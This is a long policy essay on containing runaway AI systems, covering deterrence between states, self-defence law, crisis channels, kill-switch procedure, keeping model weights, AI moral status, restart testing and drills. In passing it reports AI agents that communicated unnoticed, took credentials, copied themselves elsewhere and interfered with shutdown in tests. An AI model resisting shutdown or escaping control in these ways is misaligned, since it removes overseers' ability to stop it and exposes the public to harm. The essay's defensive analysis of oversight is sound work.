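They start from the prospect of superintelligence, AI that vastly outperforms people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A country that builds such a system could lose control of it and endanger everyone, or keep control and perhaps dominate its rivals. The rivals have a reason to disable the project either way, and a government that expects this will not attempt to dominate. The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes the position of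 the leading AI powers.

The argument depends on rivals being able to detect a dangerous project, sabotage it and avoid a wider war. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rival has a 70% chance of detecting the project in time, a 70% chance of being willing to attack it and a 70% chance of succeeding. The project then faces only about a 34% chance of sabotage, and a government that expected lasting dominance might well accept those odds.

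#### Can rivals see the project?

Hendrycks and his co-authors think espionage is relatively easy, because a single unknown flaw in a phone or a workplace messaging app could expose most AI companies. But a spy who reads a company's messages learns only what its staff know, and in July 2026 OpenAI's leaders did not understand that their own agents were communicating.

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers published by RAND, contains several related objections. Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous period may be a long one in which countries are unsure how far their rivals have got. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that civilian and military AI are often identical, so checking which is which would require access to military and commercial secrets.

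*Superintelligence Strategy* offers a partial answer. A country could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, and AI systems might carry them out and report only whether a site was complying. These inspections could distinguish a data centre serving ordinary customers from one training a dangerous model. However, the countries would have to trust the inspecting AI, and Hendrycks and his co-authors call such tools speculative, though increasingly plausible.

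#### Does sabotage work?

A saboteur could corrupt training data, make chips fail more often, or attack a data centre's cooling. Missiles could reach any data centre above ground. Burying one could make construction take three to five times as long, giving rivals more time to interfere. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist and another contributor to the collection, lists defences a country could use, including concealment, stronger security and spare capacity. He accepts that a determined attacker can look for whatever remains unprotected, which supports the case for sabotage.

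Sabotage is much better suited to preventing a dangerous system than to stopping one that already exists. Ruining a training run may delay the developer by months, but destroying the building where a finished model was trained does not stop the model if it has already copied itself elsewhere.

Covert sabotage is also a flawed deterrent, because a government that mistakes it for an ordinary fault learns nothing about its rival's willingness to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves note that training is unpredictable enough for this mistake to happen. They could reply that each act can stay secret as long as everyone knows the threat exists. But then Chinese engineers who found a model behaving strangely would have to consider whether Americans had tampered with it, and might lose hours they needed to contain it.

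#### Can escalation stay limited?

Hendrycks and his co-authors propose an escalation ladder that runs from espionage through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to strikes on data centres and wider hostilities. They think physical strikes are probably unnecessary. They want governments to explain the steps to each other in advance, develop better cyberattacks so that they do not need missiles, and build large data centres away from cities.

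Mueller warns that attacks near the top of such a ladder could lead to a major war. He also argues that the victim of a cyberattack or an assassination, unlike the victim of a missile strike, may not know whom to punish, which makes a threat to retaliate less credible. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, adds that a country could feel compelled to strike first if it believed a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent.

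James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, argues that even very advanced AI would not let a country safely invade or coerce a nuclear-armed rival, because the rival could still threaten nuclear retaliation. If he is right, governments have less reason to take extreme measures against a foreign project. But Mueller notes that they might still attack because they wrongly expected the project to succeed. Nuclear retaliation also would not protect a country from an AI system that nobody controls.

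The theory may therefore make leaders more cautious about racing for dominance, but it is a poor guide to handling an emergency. Deterrence works on a government that is still deciding whether to take a risk. If a government has already lost control of an AI system by accident, its rivals would do better to help it than to punish it.

### Self-defence against a system abroad

Article 2(4) of the Charter forbids the use of force against another country. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence if an armed attack occurs, until the Security Council has taken the necessary measures. A country that uses force in self-defence must report it to the Council immediately. Nobody has yet tested how these rules apply to a strike on a data centre that hosts a runaway AI system.

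The harm would have to be serious enough to count as an armed attack. France, Britain and the United States accept that a cyber operation can qualify if its scale and effects resemble those of conventional weapons. The attack in RAND's crisis exercise, which killed 26 people in Los Angeles, might meet that test, but if an agent only stole money, that surely would not. China urges caution in applying these rules to cyberspace, and Russia says countries have not agreed on when a cyberattack counts as an armed attack.

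It is also unclear who the attacker would be. Security Council Report explains that, in the French view, a state must have carried out the attack, directly or indirectly, for self-defence to apply. The United States accepts self-defence against non-state attackers and against imminent attacks. It has also argued, when dealing with terrorism, that it may use force in a country unwilling or unable to deal with the threat itself. An American lawyer could extend that argument to an AI system, but many governments reject it even for terrorists.

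Disputed evidence would weaken the claim further. In 2003 the International Court of Justice rejected the United States' claim that it had attacked Iranian oil platforms in 1987 and 1988 in self-defence. A mine had damaged an American warship, and the court found the evidence that Iran had laid it highly suggestive but not conclusive. If the chance that the threat was real were only 46%, as in the earlier worked example, a government would have a much weaker case.

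Even a country that had suffered an armed attack could use only force that was necessary and proportionate. A strike is hard to call necessary if the victim could block the traffic, or if nobody has asked the host to suspend the system. The victim would also need some reason to think the strike would work, since destroying one building might achieve very little if copies of the system were running in three other countries.

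The decision rule leads to a similar conclusion. In the earlier example, destroying a system and its data centres cost $30 billion and prevented $300 billion of loss if the threat was real, so it was worthwhile if the threat had more than a 10% chance of being real. Suppose the data centres are abroad, and striking them carries a 10% chance of a war that would cost $2 trillion. The expected cost rises to $230 billion, and the strike is worthwhile only if the threat has more than about a 77% chance of being real. Asking the host to suspend the system costs almost nothing, and a suspension would prevent half of a $500 billion loss. If the threat has a 46% chance of being real and the host has only a one-in-five chance of agreeing, the request still prevents about $23 billion of loss on average.

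Self-defence might justify a strike if a system was killing people, the host state would not or could not stop it, and nothing milder would work. It would not be a sound legal basis for acting on a suspicion. Ministers who thought humanity was at stake might strike anyway, but they should not expect other governments to accept the strike as lawful self-defence.

### When a defensive act looks like an attack

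A programme that hunts down copies of a rogue system has to break into computers, and their owners may see the break-in without knowing its purpose. Officials who cut an undersea cable to contain an AI agent also cut off the countries at the other end. The worst case is an electromagnetic pulse, which other nuclear powers could mistake for a first strike.

Even a purely domestic measure can alarm other countries. A country that suddenly disconnects its military networks, shuts down data centres and puts its cyber forces on alert may be containing an AI system, but it would do many of the same things before starting a war. Its rivals might respond by raising their own alert levels, which would seem to confirm to the first country that they had been planning something hostile.

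A hotline would let the first country explain. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). They also agreed to speed up work on crisis communications between their armed forces. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* notes that the Chinese statement gave few details, and that Trump wanted to limit what the United States shared. The two countries disagreed at the Security Council that same week, so they can evidently cooperate on incidents without agreeing on regulation.

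By January 2026, 121 countries had named contacts for a global list that governments can use in cyber incidents. Russia, which generally objects to the Council discussing cyber threats, advised Lebanon to use the list after the 2024 attack on pagers and other devices in the country. Governments could extend the list to AI incidents without a new treaty. The contacts would need to be available at night and able to reach whoever can stop a system.

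Advance warning works only if it reaches the right people. In January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a Norwegian research rocket that looked like a possible missile, and aides brought President Yeltsin his nuclear briefcase. Norway had notified Russia in advance, but the message had not reached the radar crew. A country about to send defensive software across a border should therefore alert network operators as well as the foreign ministry. It may hesitate because the suspect system could read the message or the host could try to block the operation. Even so, a brief notice sent through a separate channel minutes before the operation is much better than none.

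Sharing technical findings would help with disputed evidence. The accusing country could hand over network addresses, timestamps and samples of the agent's code for the host country's engineers to compare with their own records. After the July incident, OpenAI and Hugging Face established the link within a day of combining their findings. Governments will be more reluctant to share evidence, because it can reveal how their spies obtained it. They could start with the victims' logs, which seldom involve secret sources.

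### Crisis protocols and the Manchester Compact

Chatham House, a London think tank, recommends drafting "off-the-shelf" agreements in calm conditions so that governments do not have to negotiate from scratch in an AI crisis. Its example is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which limits certain refrigerant gases. An American-led draft was ready years before countries had the political will to adopt it.

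Such a draft should fix the main obligations in advance but leave parts that governments can adapt to the crisis. It should use existing means of enforcement. Crossing an agreed red line would trigger specific steps, such as a duty to report a threat. Chatham House also recommends private channels between decision-makers, because open multilateral talks are too slow for an emergency.

The most useful draft to prepare for a suspect AI system might be a short Security Council resolution under Article 40. It could call on every country to suspend identified copies on its territory for 72 hours, preserve the weights and logs, and exchange technical findings. Diplomats would fill in the system's name and the evidence. A permanent member could still veto the resolution, but it might find it easier to accept a brief, reversible measure that it had helped to write.

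Chatham House also proposes rapid-response teams drawn from the AI safety institutes of allied countries, which already test models together. Allies are the easiest place to start because they share intelligence and trust each other's engineers, but they are also the least likely to mistake each other's actions for an attack. If the system were in China, a finding by American and British experts would probably not persuade the Chinese government. The same problem affects joint attribution, in which several governments publicly name the source of an attack, as Britain and the European Union did with a Russian cyber threat in December 2024. A team should therefore include experts from the host country whenever possible, or at least give them the same data and let them repeat the analysis.

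On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a broader agreement on AI called the "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office says the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

The G20 is a sensible place to try, because it includes all five permanent members of the Security Council as well as India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia. No member has a formal veto, but the group works by consensus and its declarations are not legally binding. The United States may resist. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Arab News.

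Britain might make more progress by presenting the compact's emergency parts as crisis communication, which Washington and Beijing have already accepted, instead of as regulation. A general promise to disclose incidents would not have helped Australia much, since OpenAI eventually disclosed the break-in. The compact would be more useful if it committed each government to keep a contact on duty, pass on a warning within hours, and answer a request for a temporary suspension by a fixed deadline, giving reasons if it refused.

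## Carrying out the order, preserving evidence and restoring service

Once a minister or council has ordered a suspension, staff on duty at the developer or data centre have to carry it out, perhaps at night. They must check that the order is genuine, stop the system without destroying the evidence, and keep essential users such as hospitals supplied. They should also assume that the alarm may be false and that they may have to restart everything.

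### From the order to a confirmed stop

A phone call from somebody who sounds like the minister is weak evidence that an order is genuine, because AI can imitate voices. A digital signature is much better. The official's device uses a secret key to compute a code from the order, and the operator's software uses the matching public key to check that the code came from that device and that nobody has altered the order. The order should name the system and the measure, carry a serial number, and expire after perhaps an hour, so that an attacker can't record a genuine order during a drill and send it again a month later.

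The operator should then stop inference but leave the machines switched on. Cutting the power erases their working memory, which may hold the agents' latest instructions, the passwords they were using and the addresses of other copies. With the network disconnected, staff can copy the memory, logs and weights to storage the system cannot reach. They should also compute a fingerprint of each file, a short number that changes if anyone alters the file, and give these fingerprints to somebody outside the company. If the system is still doing harm, they should stop it first, even if they lose some evidence. Some models have interfered with shutdown in tests, so the stop controls should run on separate machines the model cannot change.

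Staff also have to revoke the agents' credentials, including any that the agents found for themselves. They should replace every credential an agent could read and end open sessions, since some services keep a user logged in after the password changes.

Essential users need a substitute, preferably before inference stops. An earlier model is often the obvious choice. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but still offers it to paying subscribers, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The company has not promised to do the same for other models, because the cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves. A model that is stored but not running cannot take over immediately, and it may have the same fault that caused the alarm.

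In a planned retirement, customers have time to adapt. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* tells them to update their code to the recommended replacement as soon as possible. They might have only minutes in an emergency, so *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) advises organisations to plan for a shutdown in advance.

Finally, staff have to confirm that no copy is running. A control panel shows only the jobs it was set up to track, so staff should also check records the AI system cannot alter, such as power readings for each rack.

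Two teams that search separately can also estimate how many copies both have missed. Suppose one team finds 20 copies and the other finds 15, with 12 found by both. The second team found 12 of the first team's 20, so it seems to find about 60% of copies. If its 15 copies are about 60% of the total, there are about 25 in all. Together the teams found 23, so about two are probably still running. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. The estimate is only good if the searches are independent. Two teams that work from the same list of servers will find the same copies and wrongly conclude that there are no others.

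### Protecting the switch from attackers

A kill switch is an attractive target because anyone who can forge an order can turn off a service that many people depend on. In August 2023, saboteurs stopped at least 20 trains near Szczecin, Poland, by broadcasting the railway's emergency stop signal. Security Affairs' *Poland’s authorities investigate a hacking attack on country’s railways* quotes an expert who says that $30 of radio equipment would be enough to send the signal, because the system did not check who had sent it.

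American trains have a similar weakness. CISA's *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol (Update C)* warns that an attacker with a suitable radio could send brake commands to the device at the back of a train, which could stop the train suddenly or make its brakes fail. CISA knew of no such attack, and an attacker could not carry one out over the internet.

The danger is greater if an attacker can also prevent the restart. *Who controls the off switch?* (Anderson and Fuloria, 2010) examines smart meters that let a utility cut off electricity remotely. In its worst case, an attacker takes over the central controls, cuts off tens of millions of homes, and then changes the meters' secret keys so that the utility cannot restore power. A similar attack on a widely used AI service could extend an outage from an hour to weeks.

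Anderson and Fuloria suggest sharing control among several organisations, keeping a backup key offline, limiting how many meters anyone can take over in a day, and delaying some commands. Some of these protections would slow down an emergency stop of an AI system. A delay as long as the 14 days they propose before a utility moves a customer to prepayment would make the stop useless. But a delay would work well for commands that change who holds the keys. One authorised official could then suspend a model within seconds, while changing the restart keys would require two people and a day's wait.

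Limits on scale can work the same way. One official might be able to suspend one developer's model, but an order covering several developers should need a second authority, because it could leave customers with no substitute. Anderson and Fuloria also want people to be able to override a meter locally. A hospital could have a similar right to keep a backup model running, as long as the backup is not the suspect model.

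Some policymakers want kill switches in chips. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* calls these "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". NVIDIA would lose business if foreign customers feared that Washington could disable its chips. Its objection is still a good one, because the same chips are in CT scanners and air-traffic radar systems, which a forged order could also disable. That is a reason to put the switch at the developer and the data centre, where a forged order would do less damage.

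Gruetzemacher argues that an automatic stop should disconnect the system if the stop mechanism is compromised, much as OpenAI's Control Room does when it breaks down. For a model that hospitals use, however, this would let an attacker cause a shutdown by breaking the stop mechanism, without forging an order. A public service should therefore switch to a backup model when its stop mechanism fails.

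Common standards would help operators recognise a genuine order. McEachran describes the Stop Rogue AI Act, a bill introduced in Congress in September 2026 that would have the US standards agency write guidelines for controlling AI agents. The guidelines could include a single format for signed stop orders, so that data centres would not have to learn a different procedure for each authority.

### Keeping or deleting the weights

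Deleting a model's weights after a frightening incident prevents a thief from stealing that copy or an employee from restarting it, but does not affect copies elsewhere. Keeping the weights lets the developer restore service after a false alarm. It also lets investigators reproduce the fault and learn how the system behaves, which could help them recognise any copies that escaped.

Suppose, using invented figures, there is a 2% chance that someone steals the stored weights and causes $10 billion in harm. Deleting them would prevent an average of $200 million in harm, or $100 million if there is an even chance that thieves already have a copy. If studying the model would reduce the chance of another $10 billion incident from 30% to 27%, keeping the weights would prevent an average of $300 million in harm and be the better choice. But if the chance of theft were 10%, deletion would prevent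 at least $500 million and be better. The decision therefore depends heavily on how well the developer can guard the weights.

The developer can make theft of the weights much harder by encrypting them, storing them offline and dividing the key among five organisations, any three of which can decrypt the weights together. No single thief or employee could then restart the model. If the organisations later agree to delete the weights, three of them can destroy their parts of the key, which makes the encrypted copy useless. Officials can therefore wait until the investigation and any appeal are over before deciding on deletion. The AI Kill Switch Act would require a company to preserve the weights after an emergency order.

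Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of models it releases or deploys for significant internal use. Its reasons include research on older models, the wishes of users who value them, and possible risks to the models' welfare. It also hopes the promise will make models less inclined to resist replacement. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic makes an exception for extreme cases, such as a legal duty to delete the weights. It also says it will try to preserve them even if the company ceases to exist.

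A government could therefore still order Anthropic to delete a model. The promise would also not cover a research model like the one behind most of the July incident, unless Anthropic had deployed it for significant internal use.

### Whether deletion could wrong the system

Some philosophers argue that a future AI system could have moral status, meaning it would matter morally in its own right. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) imagines an AI person called Emma, whose developer routinely deletes copies of her during training. It argues that destroying a person seriously wrongs them unless there is a good excuse, such as having no other means of self-defence. Death might be even worse for Emma than for a human, because she could otherwise live indefinitely. Self-defence might excuse deleting a system that nobody could stop any other way, but it is a poor excuse once the system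 is suspended and well guarded.

Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, reach a similar conclusion from American law and human rights law. They suppose that a future AI system is a legal person with a right to continued existence. A suspension that saved its weights and running state would restrict its liberty, much as quarantine restricts a human's, without ending its existence. Courts look for the least restrictive measure that protects the public, so they would usually allow a suspension but might reject deletion.

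The paper is a reply to Yoshua Bengio, Yuval Harari, Mustafa Suleyman and Max Tegmark, who worry that giving AI systems rights would make dangerous ones harder to switch off. Alexander and Simon think a legal guarantee of being restarted could even make a system less likely to resist shutdown. That would work only if the system believed the guarantee and cared more about its own future than about the task people were interrupting.

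There are serious doubts about whether any of this applies today. Alexander and Simon judge that current language models do not meet the leading criteria for personhood, and Anthropic says it is uncertain about the moral status of its models. It is also unclear what deletion would destroy. If each running copy matters morally, keeping the weights does not save it, and ordinary use ends huge numbers of them every day as conversations finish. If the weights are what matters, the loss comes from deleting the last set.

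*When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) proposes that duties to an AI system should become more demanding as the evidence of its moral status grows stronger. Weak evidence might justify keeping a backup, but requiring a formal hearing before deletion would take much stronger evidence. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) adds that losing a model can feel like a death to people attached to it, whatever the model feels. Since keeping the weights usually costs little, officials would face a real conflict between preservation and safety only if the stored copy were itself a serious danger.

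### When to restart

The developer should know what caused the behaviour before it restarts the system. The best evidence is that investigators can reproduce the failure in a sealed environment, then prevent it by changing the suspected cause. OpenAI had not yet done this when it resumed its tests on 7 July 2026. If investigators never find the cause, the developer might still restart the system with less freedom, for example without internet access.

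Testing the fix takes many runs if the failure is rare. Suppose the failure occurred in one run out of 1,000. Even if the fix did nothing, 300 test runs would have a 74% chance of showing no failures. The developer would need about 3,000 clean runs to be 95% confident that the failure had become rarer. The runs also have to match the conditions of the original incident.

Someone with no stake in the restart should review this evidence, including the original records. The system can then return in stages. Gruetzemacher suggests a "safe mode" for diagnostics until people have verified that the threat is gone. Financial firms already phase in new trading algorithms similarly. The *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, found that firms introduced them slowly, starting with small pilot trades that staff examined closely.

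A developer could begin by restoring service for a small share of low-stakes work. Essential users should generally return last if their backup is working, because a repeat of the fault would harm them most. The length of each stage should depend on how many tasks the model has completed, not on how many days have passed. If the fault affects one task in 100,000 and the first stage handles 10,000 tasks a day, the developer should expect to see it only about once every ten days, so a weekend without the fault would be little evidence that it is fixed.

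A forged all-clear could be as dangerous as a forged stop order. Gruetzemacher proposes that restarting a large power station after an emergency shutdown should require physical authentication by more than one person, and the same rule would suit restarting a suspended AI system. The record should show who approved the restart, what evidence they relied on, who objected, and what would lead to another suspension. A suspension order should also state at the outset the conditions for restarting, which the June 2026 order against the two Claude models apparently did not do.

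### Who pays for a false alarm

A false alarm can be costly even when officials decide reasonably. In the earlier worked example, a 46% chance of a real threat clearly justified suspension, yet more than half of such suspensions would be needless. Customers who lost money would have borne that loss to protect everyone else, so they have a good claim to compensation without proving that anyone made a mistake.

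The British amendment would let the High Court award compensation to an operator in some cases, but customers need a remedy too. The government should normally pay when it gave the order, and recover part of the cost from a developer whose unreliable logs caused the alarm. If compensation comes from the budget of the agency that gives the orders, officials may become too reluctant to act. A central fund would avoid this, but it would also give the agency less financial reason to avoid needless orders, so someone independent should review each order.

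Compensation should cover only losses that a sensible backup plan would not have prevented, so that businesses still have a reason to prepare. It should also be available when a developer voluntarily stops a system on reasonable evidence, because otherwise a developer that wanted its customers to be paid would have a reason to wait for an order. Paying the customers and not the developer would make developers less tempted to stop a system just to collect the money.

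Reviewers should judge officials by the evidence they had at the time. They should also examine decisions not to act, because officials who are held accountable only for false alarms will learn to wait too long. If an official hides or invents evidence, that should end the official's career, unlike an honest mistake.

### What a drill should measure

A drill is most useful if its organisers decide beforehand what to measure, because measuring the wrong thing can easily give a flattering result.

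| Measure | What to record | How the result can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to stop | From the first alarm until independent records show no activity | Starting the clock at the order leaves out the time people spent deciding |
| Copies missed | How many harmless test copies the organisers hid and the searchers did not find | The organisers hide copies only on servers the searchers already know about |
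| Services lost | Which essential users had no working substitute, and for how long | The organisers ask the developer instead of the users |
| Time to restore | From the all-clear until the last essential user has normal service | The clock stops when the model restarts |

A drill's starting point determines which delays it can reveal. In OpenAI's September incident, nearly all of the delay came before anyone gave the order, so a drill that began with the order would have missed that delay.

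Financial trading rules have required kill switches for years. According to the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys, British trading firms must be able to withdraw all their unexecuted orders immediately and must assess their own compliance every year. The FCA examined ten firms and found that all of them had adequate controls on orders before they reached the market. But some kept poor records of their tests, and some had not documented who was responsible for the controls. The FCA published no figures on how quickly the kill switches worked. A legal duty to have a kill switch may therefore produce little public evidence that it works, so an AI law should also require companies to report the results of their drills.

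Power companies have more experience than AI companies of restoring a service after everything has stopped. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, from the European grid operators' association ENTSO-E, describes an investigation by 49 experts into the blackout that hit continental Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. Operators restart a dead grid with "black-start" power stations, which can start without outside electricity. heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* reports that the restoration worked but some of these stations failed. A backup AI model that nobody has used for a year could fail too.

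In its summary of the experts' final report, Digital Substation calls for mandatory black-start tests every three years or after significant changes to certain control and protection systems. Three years between tests would be far too long for AI, because developers may replace their models several times in that period. Testing after every significant change is a better rule for AI.

Even frequent drills provide only limited evidence that a kill switch will work. A switch that fails a quarter of the time would still pass ten drills in a row about 6% of the time, and a hostile system would be harder to stop than the harmless copies used in drills. Organisers should therefore vary the conditions, for example by making the usual decision-maker unreachable or disabling the main communication channel. They should also label every drill message so that live systems reject it. Otherwise a drill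 could shut down a real service or cause a false alarm like NORAD's in 1979.
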